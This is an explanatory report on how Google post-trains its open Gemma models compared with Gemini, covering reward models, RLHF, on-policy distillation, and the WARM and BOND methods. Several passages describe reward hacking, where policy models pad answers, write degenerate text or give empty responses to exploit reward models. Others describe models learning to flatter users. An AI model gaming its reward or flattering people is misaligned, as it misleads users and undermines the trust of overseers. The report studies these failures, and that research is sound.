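# What the Gemma reports reveal about Google's post-training, compared with the Gemini reports

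## The two model families and the documents Google publishes about them

Gemini and Gemma are two families of large language models from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. A language model is a program that continues text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so people use those models through Google's apps or over a paid connection to its servers. Gemma's weights are open, so anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware, inspect them and train them further.

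Much of what makes an assistant helpful, evasive or unsafe comes from post-training, which is all the training after the first long phase of learning to predict text. Outsiders can't examine this process in Gemini, but they can at least see its effects in Gemma, because Google releases the models both before post-training and after it, as instruction-tuned models. In *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind gave research into instruction tuning as a reason for releasing both versions. Whether such research also applies to Gemini depends on how much the two families' training has in common.

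Gemma models are small. The first generation had 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 had 2, 9 and 27 billion. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five, from about 2 to 31 billion. One Gemma 4 model is a "mixture of experts", which has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time. Google keeps most Gemini sizes secret. In the Gemma 3 report's copy of a public leaderboard, the size column lists 671 billion parameters for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 but has a dash for every Gemini model. Google sells Gemini under tier names, such as Pro for the more capable models and Flash for the faster and cheaper ones.

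The current generation is Gemini 4. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners got it first, and general release followed on 13 October. Two more models came that autumn. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) covers the one Google presented as its strongest, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) covers the cheaper one.

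The table lists the main releases up to December 2026. It leaves out the many specialised models, such as those for images, speech and robotics. By early November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had 28 entries under Gemini alone.

| Date | Release | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Technical report |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | Technical report |
| February 2024 | Gemma 1 | Technical report |
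| June 2024 | Gemma 2 | Technical report |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 | Model cards |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 | Technical report, model card |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card (April), technical report (mid-2025) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Model card, Frontier Safety Framework report |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Model card, technical report (July) |
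| May to September 2026 | Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Model cards |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Model card, Safety & Security Report (both October) |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Launch posts |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Launch post |

The rest of this report covers Gemini 1.5 only partly, because it relies entirely on the Gemini 2.5 report and the Gemma reports for that generation, and these are sometimes of little help. For instance, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists test scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro beside those for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model (75.8 against 67.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam). These scores are evidence of ability but don't show how Google trained either model.

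### How post-training works

A model is first pre-trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), learning to predict the next one. The larger of the two first Gemma models was trained on 6 trillion. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. The classic way to teach it to do so is to train it first to imitate example answers and then on human judgements, and the first Gemma went through both stages.

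In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to imitate example responses to prompts. The Gemma Team used a mix of human-written and machine-written examples, all in English. To choose the mix, the team had a test model and a baseline model answer the same prompts, then had a larger model choose between the two answers without being told which model wrote each one. The team removed machine-written examples that contained personal information, toxic answers, or mistaken statements of the model's identity. It included examples of hedging and refusal because these improved scores on factual accuracy.

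Imitation has a limit: it gives the model good answers to copy but no measure of how much better one answer is than another. So the developers next ask human raters to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of responses *a* and *b*, the chance that a rater prefers *a* is the logistic function of the difference:

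$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Suppose *a* has a reward of 2 and *b* a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the formula gives *a* a 73% chance of winning. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring the rewards from the raters' known choices. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose *a* and 1.31 if the rater chose *b*, and training adjusts the two rewards more in the second case.

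The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model, called the policy model here, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to favour the kind of response that scored well. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy model optimized hard enough against it will drift towards whatever it overrates, a known problem called reward hacking. For example, if raters slightly preferred long answers, the policy model may learn to pad all its answers. As a partial check on this, the Gemma Team had a large model compare the policy model's answers with those of baseline models.

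Two other techniques appear throughout the later reports. Distillation trains a smaller student model to match the outputs or token probabilities of a larger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, which Google has used since Gemma 2, the teacher supplies probabilities for text the student has written.

Weight averaging, or model merging, combines several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. Google has applied it to both reward models and policy models, and Gemma 3 uses named methods for each.

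### What kind of document contains what

A technical report is the place to look for a training recipe. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens the company's technical reports to academic papers and refers readers who want more detail to the Gemini 2.5 report. A model card is a much shorter standard document on a model's uses, tests and limits. Google revises its cards from time to time and has also changed what they cover. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens with a note that it gives more information than earlier cards did, including about the training dataset.

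A Frontier Safety Framework report assesses whether a particular model comes near the ability levels that Google considers dangerous. The Framework is Google's set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google works through scenarios in which the model might give real help to someone seeking a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These reports describe what the finished model can do, and only incidentally how Google trained it.

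Google used a newer, longer format for Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) combines the Framework assessment with chapters on safeguards, monitoring and alignment. It runs to more than ninety pages, but its "Model Training" section begins on page 8 and ends by page 9.

Google does not always publish these documents when it releases a model. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The eventual card was six pages long, and Google told Fortune that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". Google published a model card for Gemma 4 at its launch in April 2026 but did not publish the technical report until July.

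### Four levels of disclosure

Even the technical reports vary in how much they disclose from one paragraph to the next, so it is more useful to grade each part of a recipe separately than to call a whole report open or secretive. The examples below all concern the reward model of an invented assistant, Model X.

| Level of disclosure | What the developers of Model X might write |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing. They go from SFT straight to test results, and nobody outside can tell whether a reward model existed. |
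| Step mentioned | "We then improved Model X using a reward model." |
| Method named | "We trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on human comparisons." |
| Settings reported | "The reward model has 8 billion parameters. We trained it once through 300,000 comparisons, at a learning rate of 0.00001." |

Information at the third level would be enough for an outside team to build something similar. The team could start to reproduce the original with information at the fourth level, though it would still lack the data. The lowest level describes only the document, because developers do many things they don't report.

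The level of detail in the RLHF section of *Gemma* varies widely within a few lines. The Gemma Team identifies the reward model as a Bradley–Terry model but refers to the reinforcement learning method only as "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

### How Google describes the link between the families

Google has described Gemma's relationship to Gemini in similar terms from the start. In the abstract of the first report, Google describes Gemma as "built from the research and technology used to create Gemini models". Farabet and Warkentin (2025) updated the phrase in *Introducing Gemma 3*, tying Gemma 3 specifically to Gemini 2.0. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team describes its models as "codesigned" with the Gemini family.

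These phrases are compatible with very different facts. Google may have trained Gemma with the code it used for Gemini, on the same human comparisons and against the same reward model. Or a separate team may have adopted the general methods, gathered its own comparisons and trained its own reward model on them. "Built from the research and technology" would be true in both cases. "Codesigned" describes the planning, and two models planned together might share nearly everything or very little. In the first report, the Gemma Team also uses a weaker phrase that gets less attention, describing architectures, data and training recipes as "inspired by" Gemini's. That would be an odd description if the data were the same.

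The specific links to Gemini that the Gemma Team names are mostly far from alignment. The clearest is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Gemma 1 uses a subset of Gemini's tokenizer, Gemma 3 uses the one from Gemini 2.0, and Gemma 4 uses the one from the Gemini 2.5 report. On post-training, the team says it fitted the first Gemma's reward model "similarly to Gemini". This shows that the two share a formula, which is a standard one, but not whose judgements the reward model was trained on. Gemma 1 learned from comparisons of English text, while Gemini also handles images and many other languages. If the judgements behind Gemini covered all of these, Gemma 1 cannot have used the full set.

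European Union rules require every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it trained on, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 describes the post-training data as instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family contains the same sentence. This does not show that the models share data, because the two documents match almost throughout and the sentence is general enough to fit most modern assistants. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that the Gemma summary "differs only minimally" from the Gemini one. It gave the Gemma summary a C for transparency, mainly because Google answered in generalities where the form asks for detail.

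How much Gemma can reveal about Gemini depends heavily on what the two families' reward modelling has in common. Suppose a researcher finds that Gemma flatters its users and traces the habit to the reward model. If Google trained both families against that reward model, the finding is a strong reason to look for the same habit in Gemini. If the families share only the Bradley–Terry formula, the habit may come from one batch of raters whose judgements were never used to train Gemini.

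## Gemma 2: a larger teacher and a larger reward model (2024)

An assistant can pick up habits from the example responses it imitates as well as from its reward model. For Gemma 2, Google took most of those responses from a larger model. If that model was a Gemini model, Gemma 2 may have some of Gemini's habits even if the two families never shared a reward model.

Google released the two larger Gemma 2 models in June 2024, and the smallest followed within two months. *Gemma 2* (2024) covers post-training in about a page. SFT comes before RLHF, as it did for the first Gemma, but the Gemma Team changed most of what goes into both stages and added weight averaging.

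### What changed in the recipe

For SFT, the team used both human-written and machine-generated prompts, with responses "predominantly synthetically generated by the teacher". The Gemma 2 report describes the teacher only as "a larger model". The first Gemma also learned partly from machine-written examples, but they make up most of the SFT data in Gemma 2, so it learned what a good answer looks like mainly from the teacher.

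The team filtered the responses for much the same faults as in the first Gemma and also removed duplicates. To improve factual accuracy, it again kept examples that hedge, refuse, or attribute a statement to text in the prompt. The team credits Gemini for the finding that such examples help, one of the few explicit links between the two families' post-training. Google could have applied this finding without reusing any of Gemini's data.

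The team extended the prompt collection it had used for Gemma 1.1, an update to the first generation. The only new source the Gemma 2 report names is LMSYS-chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The team used the prompts but not the answers. The report doesn't explain why, but those answers came from many developers' chatbots, and training on them would have partly trained Gemma 2 to imitate all those models. The prompts alone gave the team realistic requests that its own teacher could answer. RLHF then used the same prompts as SFT.

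The new reward model is "an order of magnitude larger" than the policy model. If that ratio held for all three sizes of Gemma 2, the reward models had roughly 20, 90 and 270 billion parameters. Because the reward model is used only in training, its size adds to the compute needed to train Gemma but not to run it. A larger reward model should judge responses better and be harder to exploit, though the team reports no test of this. As before, the team trained the reward model on comparisons of English text. The report describes the reinforcement learning algorithm only as similar to Gemma 1.1's.

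The team also oriented the reward model more towards conversations with several turns. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert in the fourth, a pecan pie recipe would answer the fourth message but be unsafe for the user. A reward model trained mostly on single exchanges may still score the recipe highly.

To test this ability, the team had people hold conversations that followed 500 scenarios, with an average of 8.4 user messages each. Raters scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The older Gemma 1.1, with 7 billion parameters, scored 3.32, while even the smallest Gemma 2, with 2 billion, scored 3.64. The 9-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 2 scored 4.04 and 4.20. These scores don't show how much the reward model contributed, because the team changed the pre-training and the teacher at the same time.

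Finally, the team ran its pipeline several times with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and averaged the resulting models. If a parameter ends at 0.2 in one run and 0.4 in another, the merged model has 0.3. This can work because the runs start from the same pre-trained model and stay fairly close to it. The team cites Ramé and colleagues' paper on WARP, a merging method it mentions by name in the Gemma 3 report. It doesn't report how many models it merged or which settings it varied.

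### On-policy distillation, step by step

The Gemma 2 report covers on-policy distillation in one sentence and cites two papers for it, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) and *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Five of the first paper's seven authors are also listed as Gemma 2 contributors.

Both papers start from a weakness of ordinary distillation, in which the student learns from fixed texts that a person or the teacher wrote. In use, the student has to continue its own text, which contains mistakes that the training texts didn't. One early mistake can lead to another because the student hasn't practiced continuing from that point. Robotics researchers had found the same problem in machines that learn by imitation. They addressed it by letting the learner act, asking an expert what it would have done in each situation the learner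 reached, and training the learner on those answers.

Agarwal and colleagues apply this remedy to language models as follows:

1. Draw a prompt from a collection. No example answer is needed.
2. Have the student write a response, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
3. Run the teacher over that response. At each position, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
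4. Measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and average over the response.
5. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce that average, then repeat with new responses from the adjusted student.

Suppose the student is adding 17 and 25 and writes "7 + 5 = 13". Where the student wrote "13", the teacher gives "12" a high probability, and training moves the student towards "12" at that position. In RLHF, by contrast, a reward model typically gives the whole response a single score, and the algorithm has to work out how much each token contributed to the score.

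For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of length *L*, with teacher probabilities *p*<sub>T</sub> and student probabilities *p*<sub>S</sub>, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{OD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot|y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot|y_{<n},x)\big)\right]$$

The second expectation makes the method on-policy because the student generates *y*. The adjustment in step 5 treats *y* as fixed and does not account for the different text that a different student would have written. Agarwal and colleagues found that this keeps training stable and computationally efficient.

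### Forward and reverse KL divergence

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they match, and it depends on which set comes first. For a teacher *P* and a student *Q*, the two versions are:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

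For an example vocabulary of three tokens, the table shows how much each token adds to the two sums, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.243 | −0.162 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.086 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.088 | 0.092 |

The totals are close because this student already resembles its teacher. They differ more when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.49 to A, 0.02 to B and 0.49 to C, so A and C are good continuations and B is a bad one. The student can produce only two distributions: one third on each, or 0.96 on A and 0.02 on each of the others.

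The forward divergence is 0.32 for the even spread and 1.24 for the concentrated pattern, so a student trained to minimize it will spread out and produce the bad token a third of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.68 for the even spread and 0.58 for the concentrated pattern, so a student trained to minimize it will nearly always produce A, a good token, but almost never C. Researchers call the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the probabilities.

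The choice of divergence could affect how closely a student matches its teacher's behavior. If a teacher refuses a certain borderline request 70% of the time, a small student trained on reverse KL might refuse it almost always, and a researcher who tested only the student would overestimate how often the teacher refuses. The Gemma Team doesn't state which divergence it used, or how much of the training text came from the student.

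*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent methods increasingly favour reverse KL because it performs better in practice. It also cites earlier work suggesting that forward and reverse KL reach the same result after enough training. If so, the choice matters mainly in short runs.

### What the two papers found

In their main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues distilled a version of T5 with about 3 billion parameters, an older Google language model, into students with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters. All the students had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the task. The researchers compared on-policy distillation with older methods that use fixed texts. The table's last column shows how many times larger the students' average improvement was with the on-policy method.

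| Task | Measure | Teacher's score | Smallest student's score before distillation | Improvement compared with older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | ROUGE-2 (overlap with a human summary) | 22 | 13.4 | 2.1 times |
| Translating English into German | BLEU (similarity to a reference translation) | 28 | 25.6 | 1.7 times |
| School arithmetic problems | Correct answers | 27.9% | 4.6% | 1.9 times |

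The on-policy method raised a summarisation score by about two points, compared with one point for an older method. It also needed less data. With 5% of the news articles and no human summaries, it beat ordinary distillation on the full set with summaries. However, it requires more computation because the student model has to keep generating new responses. In the arithmetic experiments, training took about twice as much computation.

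In the experiment closest to Gemma 2's situation, which used instructions for 62 kinds of task instead of one task at a time, reverse KL did much better than forward KL. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the main thing an instruction asks for. But forward KL did well on the arithmetic problems, and they conclude that the best choice depends on the task.

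They also combined distillation with reinforcement learning, training a student to maximize a reward while keeping it close to its teacher. In ordinary RLHF, developers usually keep the model close to its own starting point instead. The Gemma Team lists on-policy distillation under SFT, and its description doesn't suggest that it also used the teacher to constrain the model during RLHF.

Gu and colleagues apply reverse KL to the whole response. They use the teacher's probabilities as a kind of reward, where each token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the student to increase the total. Small students sometimes wrote degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that got high scores from the teacher, which is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. The total also favoured short responses,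 so much that students gave empty ones. The researchers fixed the first problem by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's while it wrote, and the second by adjusting for length.

In the paper's tests, GPT-4 graded each model's answers against reference answers. A student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.6 after fine-tuning on human answers, 51.0 after fine-tuning on its teacher's text, and 60.7 with the new method. Its 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 70.3. The advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter student from another model family, which scored 73.0 with human answers, 73.6 with the teacher's text, and 76.4 with the new method. Learning from a teacher's probabilities can therefore give different results from copying its text, and Gemma 2 did both.

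Agarwal and colleagues argue that their version is simpler and more stable. The Gemma Team cited only Agarwal and colleagues in the June version of its report and added Gu and colleagues in a later version. It did not explain whether its method drew on both. By April 2026, on-policy distillation had been studied enough to have its own survey, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026).

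### Distillation in pre-training is a separate matter

Google also used distillation in Gemma 2's pre-training, but there the purpose was to give the smaller models more information per training token. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models learned to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than learning only from the token that actually came next. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, on 13 trillion tokens.

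| Gemma 2 model | Distillation in pre-training | Distillation in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 27 billion | No | Yes |

To measure the benefit of distillation during pre-training, the Gemma Team trained two 2-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one with a 7-billion-parameter teacher used only for this test. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 over three benchmarks, and the distilled model averaged 67.7.

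The team published no such comparison for post-training. The closest data are each model's scores before and after the whole process. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, post-training added 3.9 points to the smallest model's score and 1 point to each of the others. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it added between 4.8 and 6.8 points. These gains combine the effects of SFT, on-policy distillation, RLHF and averaging. They also measure ability, so they provide little evidence of whether the teacher or the reward model did more to shape how Gemma 2 treats its users.

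### Who was the teacher?

Google has identified the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the pre-training teacher of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Ji (2024) wrote in *Gemma explained*, an article on Google's developer blog, that the smaller models learned "from the larger model (27B)". The Gemma Team's report also refers to distillation from 27 billion parameters to 9 billion.

Neither version of the report names the post-training teacher, and Ji doesn't mention it. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, another post on the developer blog, credits the 2-billion-parameter model's results to "larger models" without naming any. Kathleen Kenealy, the Gemma team's technical lead, gave a talk on launch day, and its published summary, *Unveiling the latest Gemma model advancements* (Kenealy, 2024), doesn't name a teacher either.

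The teacher's size is the best clue to its identity. The team says all three students learned from "a larger model," and no released Gemma was larger than the 27-billion-parameter one. That student must therefore have learned from a model Google had not released as a Gemma, which could be a Gemini model or an unreleased internal model. The reward model also suggests that the team could use a much bigger model inside Google, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models and this one was ten times the size of the largest Gemma.

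On-policy distillation further narrows the list of possible teachers. The teacher has to supply probabilities for text the student has just written, so the team needed to run it throughout training and read its probabilities directly, which would be difficult with another company's closed model. The usual token-by-token comparison also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini, so a Gemini teacher would have worked without conversion. So would another internal model with that tokenizer, and the two smaller students could have learned from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A Gemini teacher is likely for at least the largest model, but the evidence is circumstantial.

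The first version of *Gemma 2* (2024), dated 27 June, credits Gemini models for parts of the attention design and for a method of capping extreme values inside the network. A later version removes both credits, along with the explanation that the Gemma Team had stored only a sample of the pre-training teacher's probabilities, a shortcut that resembles one Google later described for Gemini Flash.

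The later version adds a remark, in the section on pre-training, that Gemini 1.5 also used knowledge distillation. The team doesn't specify which Gemini 1.5 model it means or what its teacher was, so the remark shows only that the two families shared a technique, not that they shared a teacher.

Outsiders may eventually be able to test the question. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) studies how to detect that a model learned from a particular teacher. In its controlled experiments, the researchers trained a small pre-trained Gemma 3 model on responses from known teachers. Benchmark scores won't settle the matter, because very different teachers can produce similar gains. The student's score on school arithmetic rose from 38% to 53% with a 120-billion-parameter teacher from OpenAI and to 52% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher from Alibaba, on the same set of prompts.

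### Copying outputs and repeating training

If the teacher was a Gemini model, Google would have shaped its behavior through Gemini's SFT data, human comparisons, reward models and reinforcement learning. Gemma 2 would have received the results as text and probabilities, without going through any of that training. It could still behave much like Gemini, and more so than one would expect of two models that share only a formula for reward modelling.

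The teacher's influence would be strongest on requests like those in Gemma 2's prompt collection. If Gemini had learned to refuse a dangerous request in many disguises, but the collection contained only the plain form, Gemma 2 would have seen only the plain refusal and would have had to generalise from it to the disguised versions. The prompts and SFT data were also only in English, so Gemma 2 could not learn the teacher's behaviour in other languages directly. Gemma 2 then went through its own RLHF, which could strengthen or remove behaviour learned from the teacher.

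Copying also makes the cause of a behavior harder to identify. In the earlier example of a Gemma model that flatters its users, if Gemma 2 learned flattery from a Gemini teacher, the cause may be Gemini's reward model rather than Gemma's. A search through Gemma's preference data would then find nothing, even though both families have the habit. Google has released neither the teacher's responses nor the reward model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the flattery came from the teacher or from Gemma's own reward model.

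The same behaviour can also have different causes inside two models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known quirk for research. Some of the teachers in the study showed the quirk only because their prompts instructed them to. The researchers removed that instruction and trained students with a different architecture on the remaining prompts and the teachers' responses. If such a student shows the quirk, it does so without the instruction that caused it in the teacher. The main finding, stated in the paper's subtitle, is that how well such models can be interpreted "strongly depends on training methodology". So even where Gemma 2 behaves just like a Gemini teacher, a researcher who finds the mechanism in Gemma's open weights can't assume that Gemini works the same way.

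## Gemma 3: named methods for rewards, reinforcement learning and averaging (March 2025)

Google named more of Gemma 3's training methods than it had for either earlier generation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* names WARM, BOND and WARP, and Google DeepMind researchers had already published a paper on each. Outsiders can use the formulas and experiments in those papers to work out roughly how Gemma 3's rewards and reinforcement learning operated. The papers also identify the models the researchers used, which is some evidence on whether Gemini's training included the same methods.

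### The published recipe

The report covers the post-training recipe in less than a page. In the first phase, Gemma 3 learned by distillation from "a large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned). The Gemma Team again does not name the teacher, but the label shows that it had itself been post-trained. The second phase was reinforcement learning "based on improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP, with rewards from three sources.

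| Source of the reward | How it scores a response |
|---|---|
| Averaged reward models trained on human feedback | Estimates how much raters would like it |
| Code execution | Runs the program the model wrote |
| Known answers to mathematics problems | Compares the model's answer with the correct one |

The code and mathematics rewards are verifiable, meaning they come from a check that needs no judgement. For the mathematics reward, the team cites work from outside Google, by the Chinese company DeepSeek and on the open model Tülu 3. Any developer with a set of solved problems can build a similar reward.

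Verifiable rewards do little to shape how a model treats its users. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model explains it plainly or first praises the user for asking. Tone, hedging and refusals depend much more on human feedback and the teacher model.

The team says the rewards were meant to improve helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction-following and multilingual ability, "while minimizing model harmfulness", but doesn't say which reward measured harmfulness. In the safety section, the team says it used both SFT and RLHF to steer the model away from undesirable behaviour, and aligned Gemma 3 with Google's safety policies, as Google does with Gemini. These policies cover child sexual abuse, harmful disclosure of personal data, hate speech and harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

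The safety policies connect Gemma's and Gemini's alignment training, but only loosely, because two teams could interpret the same rule differently and produce quite different training data. For example, they might disagree about whether a particular answer about fasting with diabetes breaks the rule on medical advice.

The team filtered the data in nearly the same way as for Gemma 2 and again kept examples of hedging and refusal. The Gemma 3 Technical Report says these examples didn't lower other scores, but it gives no figures.

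### WARM: averaging reward models

During reinforcement learning, the policy model starts to write responses unlike the ones the raters compared, and the reward model may misjudge them. *Helping or Herding* (2023) reports that reward models often disagree once training has changed what the policy model writes, even if they agree on familiar text. Raters also make mistakes when they get tired, misread things or rely on simple cues such as length or politeness. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

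Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, addressed both problems by averaging the parameters of several reward models. The name stands for "weight averaged reward models", and the method has three steps:

1. Take a model that has been through SFT and add a final layer that outputs a score.
2. Fine-tune *M* copies of it on the same comparisons, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. The copies can also start from slightly different points in the SFT run.
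3. Average the parameters φ of the copies:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The older alternative is an ensemble, which keeps all the reward models and averages their scores. An ensemble of six takes about six times the memory and computation of one reward model. WARM takes more computation to train than a single reward model, but no more to use.

Averaging works for the same reason as in Gemma 2, because the copies share a pre-trained start. Researchers call the underlying property linear mode connectivity. If φ₁ and φ₂ come from the same pre-trained model, then for any mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1:

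$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

In other words, the mixed model is at least as accurate as the same mix of the two models' accuracies. This has been observed but not proved. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), such models tend to stay in the same low-error region, so a straight line between them avoids bad settings. The property does not hold for networks trained separately from scratch.

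WARM can also be more robust than an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues explain why with a simplified network in which one layer detects features of a response and the next turns them into a score. Suppose one run learned a feature with a strength of 1 in both layers, and a second run didn't learn it. An ensemble averages the two runs' contributions, 1 and 0, which gives 0.5. WARM averages each layer first, so the feature has a strength of 0.5 in both layers and contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

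More generally, a feature that each run learns with probability *p* has a weight of *p* in a large ensemble and *p*² in WARM. A feature learned in 90% of runs therefore has a weight of 0.81 in WARM, and one learned in 20% has a weight of 0.04. The ratio between them is about 20, compared with 4.5 in the ensemble. Features that only a few runs learn are often those a model uses to memorise mistakes in its data.

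To test this, the researchers swapped the labels on 25% of the training comparisons. The averaged model agreed with fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did, so it had memorised less. It did slightly worse than the ensemble on correctly labelled training examples but better on summaries from new models. The differences were at most a few percentage points.

The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained ten small reward models and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. A larger reward model, not used in the training, served as a control. When the policy model trained against a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. With averaged reward models, the control score peaked higher and collapsed later.

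A policy model trained for 3,500 steps with the average of six reward models won 99.8% of comparisons with the model it started from. It won 79.4% against a policy model trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak.

These win rates may not reflect human preferences. A large model from PaLM, the Google model family that preceded Gemini, supplied the preference labels for training and also judged the final comparisons. Earlier work had found that such labels agree well with human ones, but the experiment directly measured only how well the policy model's responses did in PaLM's judgments.

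WARM also can't remove a bias that all the reward models share. Ramé and colleagues give length as an example. If each reward model relies mainly on how long a summary is, the average probably will too. *Helping or Herding* reports that shared pre-training data limits the diversity of reward models, and WARM works only for models with the same pre-training. Averaging is therefore one of several defences. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes another, and also lists ensembles and methods for handling ambiguous labels.

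If a researcher finds that Gemma 3 flatters its users, the habit is more likely to come from the human feedback, the teacher or pre-training than from an accident in one reward model. Averaging would have weakened a bias that only one run had learned. But if raters regularly rewarded flattery, every reward model would learn to reward it, and the average would keep nearly all of the bias.

### BOND: learning to match the best of N

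To limit reward hacking, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy model moves away from an anchor, normally the model as it was after SFT. Training then aims to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}})$$

Here π stands for the policy model's probabilities, *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy model exploits the reward model if β is too small and barely improves if β is too large.

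Best-of-N sampling is another way to get high rewards, and it needs no further training. The model writes *N* responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. This works well, but each answer takes about *N* times as much computation. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce responses of that quality on the first attempt. BOND is short for "best-of-N distillation", although the "teacher" is only the model's own highest-reward responses.

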